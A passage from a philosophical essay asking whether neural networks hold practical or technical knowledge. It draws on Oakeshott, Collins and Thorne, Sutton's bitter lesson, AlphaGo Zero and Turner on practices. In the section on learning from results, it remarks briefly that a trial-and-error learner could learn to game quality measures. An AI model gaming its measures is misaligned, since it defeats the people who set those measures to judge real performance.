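Collins and Thorne argue that physicists acquire these standards through apprenticeship and conversation, which models take no part in. They concede that a model might reach similar criteria by chance, since mainstream physicists write so little about interferometers without a vacuum. But they think physicists would not accept a measure of what is common in print as a substitute for judgement, because it would exclude every new idea. The respondents did not rule out new ideas in this way, and one mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Physicists had earlier considered some unlikely claims by Joseph Weber because they respected him.

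The survey is good evidence about how experts judge but weaker evidence about models, because Collins and Thorne do not report giving the paper to a model. Much of what the physicists relied on had also left written traces. The journal had published an open letter complaining of censorship, and the moderators of the main physics preprint server had placed Clapham's last forty submissions in a category that physicists take less seriously. A model could perhaps learn to predict the experts' verdict from signs like these.

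A model would have to reach the same result differently. If a physicist hasn't heard of a journal, that is evidence about its standing, because she has read what people in her field read. But a model trained on much of the web may have processed the fringe journals along with the respectable ones.

### The laser that visitors could copy

The transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser, which British laboratories struggled to copy in the 1970s, is a clearer case because physicists later worked out what the unsuccessful builders had been missing. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, explains that a current passing through gas at atmospheric pressure tends to collapse into an arc, like a spark, instead of spreading evenly. The TEA laser avoids this with a pulse too short for an arc to form.

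A capacitor about the size of a car battery sends the pulse through a lead to the laser's top electrode. Every lead has some inductance, which opposes changes in current, and a longer lead has more. If a voltage V acts across an inductance L, the current grows at the rate V/L, so doubling the inductance halves the rate. If the lead is too long, the current grows too slowly for the laser to work.

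A circuit diagram shows that a lead joins the capacitor to the electrode, but not how long the lead is. Collins told *Physics Today* in a Q&A (2021) that someone working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. Someone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because that was how the other laboratory did it. Collins and Thorne think the inventor probably had inductance in mind, but the people who copied him didn't need to think about it. Builders generally understood and described the difference in terms of inductance only later.

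In a passage quoted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that the published papers were detailed enough to include machining instructions for the electrodes and manufacturers' part numbers. In *Changing Order* (1985), he also reported that nobody succeeded in building a laser with help from a middleman who had not built one himself, and that some people failed even after contact with a successful builder. The comparison with the middleman is unfavorable to a language model, which may have processed every paper on a laser but has never built one.

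Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, calls it "unrecognized knowledge" when a practitioner does something important without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. The laser frame fits this description well. But once somebody had recognised the missing knowledge, it could be written in one sentence telling people to keep the lead short. The case shows that written accounts can lag behind practice, but it does not support Oakeshott's stronger claim that part of a practice can never be formulated. Collins and Thorne accept that people can make any particular piece of such knowledge explicit, but say that more of it keeps appearing as scientists try new things.

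The laser case also makes it hard to object that networks only copy. The successful visitors copied too, without understanding why the frame mattered, and Collins treats them as his model of people acquiring tacit knowledge. They differed from the unsuccessful builders in having seen the frame itself rather than a diagram that left it out. A photograph might have shown where the capacitor went, although Collins thinks no photograph can convey some of what people learn by pointing and feeling. Collins and Thorne's argument is about models trained on text, so it has less force against a network that learns from images or from recordings of people at work.

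### Whether models improve because people write more

Collins and Thorne argue that the great improvement in language models doesn't count against this view, because much of it took place in human writing. A model gets a question wrong, people discuss the failure online, the discussion becomes training text, and a later model answers correctly. Developers can shorten the process by correcting a model's answers by hand. In both cases people supplied the understanding. Collins and Thorne's evidence is a set of puzzles based on the Monty Hall game show problem, including one they invented so that nobody could already have written about it.

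They also began a longer test in April 2025 by asking a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism. All of the models said no. They plan to keep asking, because the United States government has promised new research on the causes of autism, which may change what is published. If the answers change, that will show that a model's statements about a disputed fact follow the text it was trained on, which few people doubt, but not that its ability to write a program or follow a proof improves for the same reason.

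The article also states its thesis in a stronger and a weaker form. At one point Collins and Thorne write that models seem to be getting cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer". Elsewhere they say that architecture, scale and training methods matter too, and that they have identified one class of apparent improvements, which depends on people writing more. The weaker claim is much more plausible, but it doesn't support their conclusion that the intelligence is in the humans and not in the models. If design and training can also produce improvements, someone has to find out which cause produced a given one. One way is to train a small network and a large one on the same text. Engineers have done this many times, and the larger network usually predicts new text better, which additional human writing can't explain.

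The appeal to corrections by hand is also hard to check. If a model succeeds at something nobody has written about, a defender can always suppose that a developer put the answer in. Developers do make such corrections, but outsiders can rarely tell whether they made one in a particular case. Collins and Thorne themselves say only that discussion of an earlier puzzle "presumably" reached the model that later solved it, and they call its success with one further variation puzzling.

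Collins and Thorne make a different concession about speech. Models can now handle spoken language, so developers could add conversation to the training data. Collins and Thorne think this would be dangerous without the boundaries that scientists keep around their expert groups, because the models would absorb everyone's talk and not just the experts'. They can imagine a model joining the gravitational-wave physicists and learning from their conversation as Collins did, although it would still lack a prior apprenticeship in physics as a whole. If they are right, networks lack the knowledge that experts pass on in speech because nobody has recorded the right conversations or arranged them in the order a student would meet them, not because of anything inherent in networks. This is a serious practical obstacle, but it does not show that networks can copy only what people have put into words.

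Collins and Thorne also decline to consider whether human understanding grows in the same way, by taking in what other people have worked out. Their argument needs an answer, because a physics student also gets most of her knowledge from other people, and nobody concludes that all the intelligence is in her teachers.

### Arguments for a permanent limit

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI expert Jobst Landgrebe argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that the limit is mathematical and permanent. Smith (2024) summarises the argument in *LLMs and practical knowledge* and connects it with Polanyi.

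Smith considers tasks that call for practical knowledge, such as resolving a dispute, looking after children in an unfamiliar house or managing a company. He says that to do them a machine would have to predict the behaviour of a complex system, a term he applies to every organism, family and conversation but not to a car or the solar system. He argues that this behaviour has no regular statistical distribution, so no collection of past data will represent what the system does next. Because a network is a statistical model, which works only if its training data represent the cases it is used on, Smith concludes that no network will ever do these tasks.

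This view would rule out much more than Collins and Thorne do, because recording more conversations would not help. But Smith's own examples count against it. He says nobody can get representative data on how one remark in a conversation follows another, yet he lists producing and interpreting language among the few things machines have already mastered. He also gives the two sounds of "th", as in "this" and "thin", as an example of practical knowledge, since English speakers use them correctly without knowing the rule. Speech programs trained on recordings now pronounce both correctly.

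The weak step in Smith's argument is the move from doing a task to predicting a system. A good mediator can't predict how a quarrel will go, but she notices how people react to each remark and adjusts the next one. People learn to manage conversations from only their own unrepresentative past, so success can't require the kind of data that Smith says is unavailable. He could answer that people have practical knowledge to fall back on and networks don't, but that assumes the point in dispute.

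In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined form as the marks and sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually involves things outside language. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded people and learns to predict their messages well enough to take one person's place. When the other person meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

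Bender and Koller were criticising claims that the language models of the time understood text, and they allowed that a system might learn meaning if its training data included more than form. As a prediction about performance, the octopus story now looks wrong, because current models answer such questions sensibly. The octopus had seen only the chat of two people, whereas a language model's training text contains many descriptions of sticks, bears and emergencies. Bender and Koller can still say that a useful answer doesn't prove that the model understands it. Collins and Thorne are more generous about settled knowledge, since they expect a model to be reliable wherever experts agree in print, but they leave open whether it understands anything.

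### Whether the origin of a competence matters

Suppose that a model trained on text judged fringe papers exactly as the gravitational-wave physicists do, including papers on subjects that arose after its training ended. An editor who wanted only the verdicts would not need to care that it had never talked to a physicist. Collins and Thorne could say that the model mimicked the physicists' knowledge without sharing it, but that would not change its verdict on any paper.

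Nobody can test a performer on every case, and knowing where its competence came from helps predict how it will do on the rest. A builder who has copied the frame and one who understands inductance may own identical lasers. If both have to fit the laser into a smaller box, only the second knows that the lead must stay short while the frame can change. Competence that came from published papers deserves less trust on questions that physicists are still debating informally. But that is a reason to test it on those questions, and the result should count for more than the origin.

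Where a model's skill comes from also affects what happens later. Collins and Thorne call the models' skill at reviewing literature parasitic on human work. If a laboratory stopped training students because a model could already answer their questions, fewer people would be left to discover new things worth writing down, even if the model's current answers were good.

### Models that learn by trial and error

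Collins and Thorne's theory fits a model trained only to predict what people wrote, but it fits less well when training also rewards results. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, scores a program's many attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Developers now train language models similarly on programming tasks and mathematical problems, where another program can check the answer. These models start from human text but can then learn methods that nobody has written about.

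Collins and Thorne partly allow for this. They accept that machines can far exceed people at games with fixed rules, and expect them to be useful in hypernormal sciences for the same reason. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu and the technology policy scholar Venkatesh Narayanamurti take a similar view. They compare the written record of science to the tip of an iceberg, and note that scientists rarely publish their failures. They grant that mathematics looks like an exception, since language models have solved some of the well-known problems that Paul Erdős collected, and suggest that models do well there partly because mathematicians document their work so thoroughly. But computers can often check answers in mathematics, so trial and error would explain the success equally well. A fairer test would use a skill that people have hardly written about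 but whose results are easy to check.

Building a TEA laser was such a skill in the early 1970s. Collins told Physics Today that anyone could see when one was working, because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. A machine that could move the capacitor and measure the beam might have arrived at the short lead without visiting anyone or knowing about inductance.

The early gravitational-wave detectors were different. When Collins studied them, he could not tell which ones worked, because the scientists still disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything. Trial and error would not have helped, since the only available measure of success was the physicists' own opinion, which they were still forming in conversation.

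## The view that learning from data is a new technical rationalism

A machine that found the short laser lead by trial and error would not need to read the physicists' papers or spend time with them. Many AI researchers think machines should learn this way wherever they can, using as little existing human knowledge as possible. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known statement of this view. A follower of Oakeshott could read it as an admission that the rationalists were wrong, or as the most thorough form of rationalism yet proposed.

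### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they protested that brute force was not how people played. The same thing happened in the board game Go twenty years later, once programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.

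In speech recognition and vision, too, programs with less built-in human knowledge replaced those with more. In a competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, programs that used linguists' knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Early vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. The networks that replaced them build in only a few general assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

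According to Sutton, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps in the short term and pleases them. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach. He attributes this mainly to the falling price of computation, because a project designed around today's computers soon has to compete with methods that use much more powerful ones. He also argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so designers should stop looking for simple theories of space, objects or other agents, and build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such things for itself.

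### Vindication or relapse

A critic of rationalism could have made much of this argument. The researchers who lost had tried to build in what Sutton calls "how we think we think", and Ryle had warned against treating the principles extracted from a skill as the cause of skilled performance. Sutton's cases also go further than the failure of expert systems, because linguists and chess masters had a great deal of explicit knowledge, and the programs built on it still lost.

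But Sutton's remedy looks very much like Bacon's universal method of inquiry, to which Oakeshott traced rationalism. The procedure for training a network is just as mechanical and general. An engineer can write the rule for adjusting a weight on one line, a computer can apply it without insight, and the same rule works for chess, speech and photographs.

Bacon also wanted the inquirer to first clear his mind of received opinion, and Descartes wanted to build on ground that was entirely his own. Oakeshott's rationalist politician wants a blank sheet, a *tabula rasa*, and will erase anything his ancestors wrote on it before he begins. The DeepMind researchers who built the Go program AlphaGo Zero said with some pride that it started *tabula rasa*.

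Oakeshott's criticism of Hayek fits Sutton rather well. Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* attacked central planning, but FEE's *Michael Oakeshott on Rationalism in Politics* (2009) recounts that Oakeshott thought the book's main significance was that it offered a doctrine. "A plan to resist all planning may be better than its opposite," he wrote, but it belonged to the same style of politics. Sutton likewise tells researchers not to plan the contents of a mind, but his advice is itself a general principle, drawn from the history of several fields and meant to hold in the next one.

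VoegelinView's *Hayek and Oakeshott on Rationalism* defends the charge of rationalism against Hayek, though it finds his later work much closer to Oakeshott's. On this account, Hayek still equated reason with abstract reasoning, and so classed useful habits as "nonrational". He also designed a model constitution, even though he praised institutions that nobody had designed. Sutton similarly wants engineers to design the process that produces minds, but not the contents of those minds.

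These two readings of Sutton conflict less than they seem to, because the charge of rationalism is about how researchers work, while the claim of vindication is about what a machine needs to be competent. Researchers may hold a rigid doctrine about how to build machines and still build machines that don't rely on one.

Even as a description of researchers, the charge is only partly right. Oakeshott quotes Bacon's promise that his method "places all wits and understandings nearly on a level". Training large networks has not done this. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute likens getting these models to work well to alchemy. If so, the textbook procedure abridges what engineers do, much as a cookery book abridges what cooks do.

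### Go without the tradition

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more area than the other. People have played Go for more than two thousand years, and strong players have usually learned from stronger ones. A player has roughly 250 possible moves at each turn, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) there are about 10^170 legal positions, far too many for a program to search exhaustively.

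DeepMind's first successful program, AlphaGo, began with the tradition. Its developers trained a network to predict the moves that human experts had made in 30 million positions. The program then improved by playing against itself, and the developers used those games to train another network to judge who was winning. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A year later DeepMind dropped the human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero learned in a loop:

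1. A single network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a list p giving a probability for each legal move. The other is a number v, an estimate of how likely the player is to win.
2. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using p to choose which moves to explore and v to judge the positions they lead to. The move it explores most is usually better than the one p alone would have suggested.
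3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game and records the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to bring p closer to the choices that the search made and v closer to z. The improved network then plays the next games.

The loop needs no teacher, because the network plays slightly better with search than without it and then learns from the moves the search produces.

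*Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaGo Zero overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours. In that time it rediscovered many joseki, the standard corner openings, from beginner to advanced. It also found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge.

This result counts against the view that the bitter lesson vindicates Oakeshott. He used chess as an example of apprenticeship, saying that a pupil gets style and insight into the game from his master along with a knowledge of the moves. AlphaGo Zero had neither a master nor any record of masters' play. A defender of Oakeshott could make the weaker claim that competence has to originate with practitioners. AlphaGo is consistent with that claim, but AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample unless its own earlier versions count as practitioners. It played millions of games and built on what had worked, so it had a practice of a sort, though not an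 inherited one.

AlphaGo Zero's success is also awkward for anyone who calls the bitter lesson rationalism, because Oakeshott used that word for a mistake. What the program learned isn't obviously technical knowledge either. Its engineers can publish every weight, but they can't turn its judgement of a position into directions that a student could learn from a book. The joseki, Go's standard corner sequences, count slightly against both rationalists and traditionalists. A rationalist who dismissed tradition as mere prejudice would have to explain why the program rediscovered so many of them without seeing human games, and a traditionalist would have to explain why centuries of masters had missed the others it found.

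Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the program had not started from nothing. Its developers gave it the rules and a way of representing the board, and they needed knowledge of Go to build it. Oakeshott had made a similar point about the self-made man, who always depends on a large inheritance he doesn't recognise.

Later programs have needed less of this help. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and how its successor MuZero learned to play without being given the rules. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), Liu and Wang trained a program without using search, and it reached about the level of AlphaGo after five months on seven graphics processors. But people still supplied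 all these programs with games that have an objective result or score.

In Go, tradition is a means to winning, and the rules define winning without mentioning tradition. In cookery, tradition also helps to settle what a good sauce is. No program could learn to cook through self-play, because cookery has no rules that determine who has won. AlphaGo Zero therefore refutes the general claim that competence must come from practitioners, but its counterexample is an activity in which success does not depend on their judgement. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports Marcus's point that the program could not cope with variations of Go without more training, whereas Oakeshott's player who knows one game learns the next one faster.

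### The human knowledge in the data

Language models are often cited as proof of the bitter lesson because they improved so much as developers made them larger. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, points out that Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, which leaves out the knowledge of everyone who wrote the text it learns from.

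Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled people. A program can generate any number of games, of whatever kind is needed, using only computation, but people have to write texts, and how good a text is depends on its writer's reasons for writing it. On her view, enlarging language models has therefore increased their dependence on human work. Text generated by another model doesn't remove this dependence, because it can teach a model what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summary still have to come from people.

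Sutton also has doubts. In a September 2025 podcast interview, which Rogers quotes, he agreed that language models use massive computation but called them "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether systems that get their data from experience would overtake language models.

If Rogers is right, a language model is a poor example of the rationalist's empty mind. Its weights start out random, but a general training method fills them with the received opinion of a tradition, which Bacon wanted to throw away. Her argument also supports the fallback that AlphaGo Zero undermined, at least for language, because a language model has to learn what people say and write.

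Developers now choose training data partly by testing which mixture scores best on particular benchmarks. Rogers goes too far when she likens this to the old practice of writing out hundreds of patterns by hand. An engineer writing a pattern had to know what it was, but someone who picks the higher-scoring of two sets of text need not know what in it helps. Although both methods put human knowledge into the model, selecting data by score doesn't require anyone to formulate that knowledge.

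OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* uses Sutton's own reasoning against him. A system that doesn't imitate people has to rediscover what evolution and culture have already found, which would take an enormous amount of computation. This is a good argument for starting from what people know, but it doesn't show that a learner should stop there.

### Learning from results

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, thinks it would be a mistake to stop at learning from human examples. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitation can make a machine competent at many things but probably can't, on its own, make it superhuman in many important subjects and tasks. One reason they give is that human data doesn't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They expect future systems to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions.

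"Welcome to the Era of Experience" objects in particular to training on expert opinion. If an expert rates a cake recipe before anyone has baked it, a program trained on that rating can't learn to prefer a recipe whose merits the expert fails to see. The paper proposes letting the program learn from whether people who ate the cake found it tasty. It calls such a signal a grounded reward, and its other examples include exam results, resting heart rate and the strength of a material.

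Oakeshott wrote that the rationalist doesn't neglect experience but insists that it be his own. This closely fits Silver and Sutton's "era of experience", in which AI systems learn mainly from their own experience. Silver and Sutton also suggest that a system trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that each advance since then required people to test inherited ideas against the world. That is true, but the physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had first learned it, mostly from other physicists. And if people give a system feedback on how a cake tastes, their tastes come from a tradition of eating.

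The method works best when a computer can check the answer. In one common version, the language model attempts the same mathematical problem several times, without needing to be shown how to solve it, and another program scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training program makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.

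If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It must already succeed occasionally, and it usually can because it was trained on human text. AlphaGo Zero could begin with no examples because one side wins a game of Go even when both play at random. The systems that Silver and Sutton describe mostly began with human work. AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and a proof-checking program tested each one. The Chinese company DeepSeek likewise took a model that had already learned from text and, in its own words, gave it "the right incentives". Both look more like cases of learning from people and then surpassing them than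 like a purge of the mind.

People also have to build the tests. The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that make practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Rogers reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly thinks this stage of training takes more knowledge engineering than learning to predict text did.

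The knowledge that comes back in this way is technical knowledge. The builder of a practice environment doesn't have to write down how to do the task, as the builder of an expert system did, but does have to write down, in terms a computer can check, what counts as having done it. This is easy for a proof, but for a well-run office it may be as hard as writing the rules was. The business scholar Ethan Mollick, whom *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* quotes, suggests that an organisation could train agents on examples of good results without understanding its own unwritten processes, provided it can define quality. The essay replies that most organisations can't define it, and that people soon learn to game the measures adopted instead. A program that learns by trial and error could also learn to game them.

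### Where built-in knowledge still helps

Some of the history Sutton describes is less one-sided than he suggests. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, examined some 200 million chess positions a second at its peak but evaluated them using about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. One feature, which proved critical in the second game of the match, concerned how far a rook's power extends past a pawn that might be about to capture another. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997, and complains that Sutton's claim about what "ultimately" works doesn't help someone choosing a method for the next five years.

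More recent cases also favour a mixture of learning and human design. The chess program Stockfish had excellent hand-built search but judged positions by criteria that people had written. Its developers replaced those criteria with a small trained network and kept the search. It then beat Leela, a program that had learned by playing itself and used a network hundreds of times larger. Nielsen reports that in some areas of physics, networks are close to useless until researchers build in the symmetries of the problem, such as the laws staying the same after a rotation. Engineers write the software for operating systems and pocket calculators by conventional programming.

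Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen quotes, offers the explanation that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express mathematically. People can state a symmetry exactly, and building it into a system helps, but nobody has managed to state exactly what makes a chess position promising, and there the learned network did better than the written criteria. This is close to Oakeshott's own division of labour between technique and practice. It gives the critics of rationalism a better case than the bitter lesson does, because they accepted writing down what can be written down and objected only to the assumption that this was all there is to know.

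### High-tech modernism

James C. Scott used the term high modernism for the outlook behind large state schemes that overrode the *metis* of farmers and sailors. Officials made society legible by sorting people and things into standard categories, and then often rearranged society to fit them. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* that machine learning continues this classification by other means. Until the 1970s, American lenders relied on broad categories such as sex, marital status and neighbourhood. After the law forbade this, they moved to scores for individuals, and machine learning has since added much fainter signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

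One reply is that a learned model need not simplify what it models, or at least not in the way an official form does. Farrell and Fourcade concede much of this, accepting that machine learning discards much less information than a bureaucracy did and that its categories can be very narrow. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups. They also accept that learned categories capture tacit information, sometimes with uncanny accuracy. If Scott's officials failed because they ignored what local people knew, a model trained on what local people do might partly correct that mistake.

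The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay answers that every such model is a coarse-graining, meaning a representation that keeps some features of its subject and drops the rest, and that training for good average performance sacrifices rare cases to common ones. Suppose 98 of a hundred joints of meat need 60 minutes in the oven, two need 90, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. The prediction with the smallest total squared error is the average, 60.6 minutes, which suits the 98 and leaves the other two raw in the middle. If the data recorded that those two were on the bone, a network could get all hundred right. A model with enough weights can therefore keep a great many distinctions, provided its data reflects them.

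Simplifying isn't enough to make machine learning rationalist. The same essay also counts gossip and macaques' rough sense of who would win a fight as coarse-grainings. A bank manager who had known a borrower for twenty years would also have based the decision on a few things. Farrell and Fourcade's stronger objection concerns what people can do when a classification is wrong. When lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them Black, anyone could see it on a map, but an applicant whose phone battery has counted against her will probably never find out.

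## The view that one distinction cannot decide the question

The remaining view of networks is that "practical or technical?" combines several questions, including whether a skill consists in knowing facts, whether skilled people all share some one thing, and whether anyone can write the skill down. The answers for a network may not all support the same classification. Oakeshott, for example, holds that technical knowledge can be put into rules and learned from a book. A lending model that marks an applicant down for her phone battery meets only the first condition, because its procedure is exact enough for a computer to run, but no loan officer could learn lending by reading it.

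### Knowing how as knowing a fact

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism, the doctrine Ryle had attacked, by arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Part of their case is grammatical. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a fact that answers the question "where can I find one?" "Knows how to swim" has the same form, so it should also describe knowledge of an answer. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* gives a simplified version of the view, in which Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, "under a practical mode of presentation", that such-and-such is a way for her to ride one.

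The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a non-swimmer whose instructor points at someone in the pool and says that she could swim that way too. She now knows a true answer to the question of how she could swim, but she would still drown. An intellectualist can say that she doesn't know this fact in the practical way, under a "practical mode of presentation", but critics suspect that this assumes the know-how it should explain. Stanley later suggested that the non-swimmer knows only how she could swim after training. The encyclopedia cites a case against this, in which Mary, a good swimmer, forgets how she swims. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim now, with her body as it is, yet she would drown too. *Practical modes of presentation* (Glick 2015) concludes that such modes can't adequately solve the problem.

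Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the notion by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can already execute. On her account, a swimmer represents swimming practically by breaking it down in the same way.

Intellectualism leaves open whether networks have only technical knowledge, because the fact Hannah knows may be expressible only by pointing at a rider and saying "like that". Oakeshott could accept that her skill consists in knowing this fact and still deny that she could have learned it from a book. If Pavese is right, a network's weights might even count as a practical representation, because they direct operations that the hardware can execute.

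Having an ability would not be enough for know-how. In Katherine Hawley's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates the way she taps the packet without noticing. Susie reliably annoys Joe but doesn't know how to annoy him. The program that recognised horses by a watermark succeeded in a similarly accidental way. Many on both sides of the dispute think that know-how is tied to being able to do something intentionally. If they are right, whether a network has know-how depends on whether it does anything intentionally, and the distinction between facts and abilities doesn't help answer that.

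Brandt (2025), in *Ryle vs. intellectualism*, replies on Ryle's behalf that the two positions differ less clearly than philosophers assume, because Stanley and Williamson never give a clear and meaningful account of what know-how is. Brandt blames their method of analysis, which Ryle had once used but had given up by the time he wrote about know-how. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, also thinks that asking whether know-how is "a fact" or "an ability" misreads Ryle, who mainly wanted to explain action. Jackson reads Ryle as finding know-how only where people progressively modify their own behaviour to meet new challenges.

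These readings of Ryle shift attention to what a network does when something goes wrong. Most networks keep their weights fixed once training ends, but a language model can change course within a conversation after a correction. An experimenter can test how well it does this without deciding whether what it has learned is a fact or an ability.

### Similar conduct from different habits

The common claim that a language model has absorbed a tradition, such as medicine or English prose, assumes that the tradition's members share something the model can absorb. The philosopher Stephen Turner came to doubt this assumption in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994). He started out respecting Oakeshott and Polanyi and hoping to contribute to the theory of tradition, but ended up arguing that the idea of tradition, in its standard forms, should be dissolved.

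Turner (2013) restates the argument in *Tacitness in Practice Theory*. He grants that explicit rules may need something tacit to supplement them, but denies that this tacit part must be the same in everyone. Theorists usually infer that people share a framework because they could not communicate without one. Turner objects that some process would then have to reproduce the same thing in many people without error, when even ordinary explicit communication is full of errors. He calls such a means of transmission "little short of magical". People actually learn through training, in which a teacher corrects what the pupil does. Training can make performances alike even if different things produce them. If one apprentice lifts the pan when the sauce changes colour and another when the whisk starts to drag, both may make a good sauce, and the master will have no reason to correct either.

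A small calculation shows the same thing in a machine. Suppose two programs predict roasting time in minutes from a joint's mass m, in kilograms, and its price p, in pounds, and every joint in the training data costs £10 a kilo. One program learns the formula 30m and the other learns 10m + 2p. Both formulas give the same time for every joint in the data, such as 60 minutes for a 2-kilogram joint at £20, so the data cannot distinguish them. If the butcher then halves his prices, the first program still predicts 60 minutes for that joint, but the second predicts 40.

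Turner (2002), in *Brains/Practices/Relativism*, starts from the connectionist, or neural network, view that people learn by adapting to input, and so each person develops distinct patterns of response. People have no common "server" from which to download a shared framework. In Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner's *An Interview with Stephen Turner*, he says that what people share is public, such as objects and performances. His 2013 chapter gives the example of American Indians, who became skilled riders after horses arrived from Europe but may have owed little or nothing to European horsemanship.

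If Turner is right, doctors don't share a single thing called the medical tradition, so admirers of a network trained on medical writing can't claim that it has absorbed one. The network has formed its own habits in response to doctors' public performances, roughly as a medical student does. Critics also can't disqualify it merely because it differs internally from a human practitioner, since practitioners differ internally from one another.

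An engineer can copy a network's weights exactly, which no one can do with a person's habits, so a million copies of a network can have identical habits. Human practitioners whose habits differ may catch one another's mistakes, but identical copies given the same case will tend to make the same mistake.

Some of Turner's critics think he goes too far. *Tacitness in Practice Theory* reports Joseph Rouse's objection that something counts as a practice because it divides actions into correct and incorrect, and so is not a hidden cause. *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (1998) calls Turner's account in terms of individual habits "needlessly atomistic". The roasting programs suggest a further limit. If the data had included joints at many prices, all needing 30 minutes a kilo, only the formula 30m would have fitted them. Learners who face a wide enough range of cases may converge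 on similar methods without any magical transmission, because the task allows few others. Turner's argument shows that similar conduct is poor evidence of similar inner states, but it does not show that the inner states differ.

### Whether a file of weights is a rulebook

A more direct objection is that a network's knowledge is technical after all. An engineer could print the network's weights along with the procedure for using them, and anyone who followed the printed instructions would get the network's output. According to this objection, the engineer would then have formulated the skill, and whatever can be formulated is technical knowledge.

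*Knowledge as Code* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a text can contain know-how. It describes code as the first medium in which people write down know-how and the machine that reads it also executes it. It also discusses a different view, held by the computer scientist Allen Newell, that a data structure only represents knowledge and the knowledge itself belongs to the agent whose behaviour it explains. On his view, the format of the file can't show what kind of knowledge the network has.

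Even without Newell's view, the objection fails, because it relies on an ambiguity in "can be formulated". The phrase has at least three meanings:

- **Computable:** a finite procedure produces the right output.
- **Statable:** someone can express the skill so that a person grasps what the statement says.
- **Learnable:** a person can acquire the skill from the statement.

The instruction to keep the laser's lead short meets all three conditions. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle is computable and statable, but nobody learns to ride from it. "Take the pan off when the yolks are about to set" is statable, but it isn't computable until someone specifies what "about to set" looks like. The weights of a large network are computable but meet neither of the other conditions. With ten billion weights, producing one word takes roughly ten billion multiplications. A person doing one a second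 would need more than three hundred years, and the calculation would teach her nothing about sauces.

Oakeshott needed the claim that practical knowledge cannot be learned from a statement of it. His remarks on cookery books and apprentices do not support the computational claim that no finite procedure could do what a skilled person does. The claim that nobody can state the skill would not have been enough either, because a planner might have an accurate and intelligible account of how a society works and still be unable to govern from it, like the person with only a cookery book. Oakeshott often wrote as if what nobody can learn from a statement is also what nobody can state, but the bicycle formula states a skill that nobody can learn from the formula alone.

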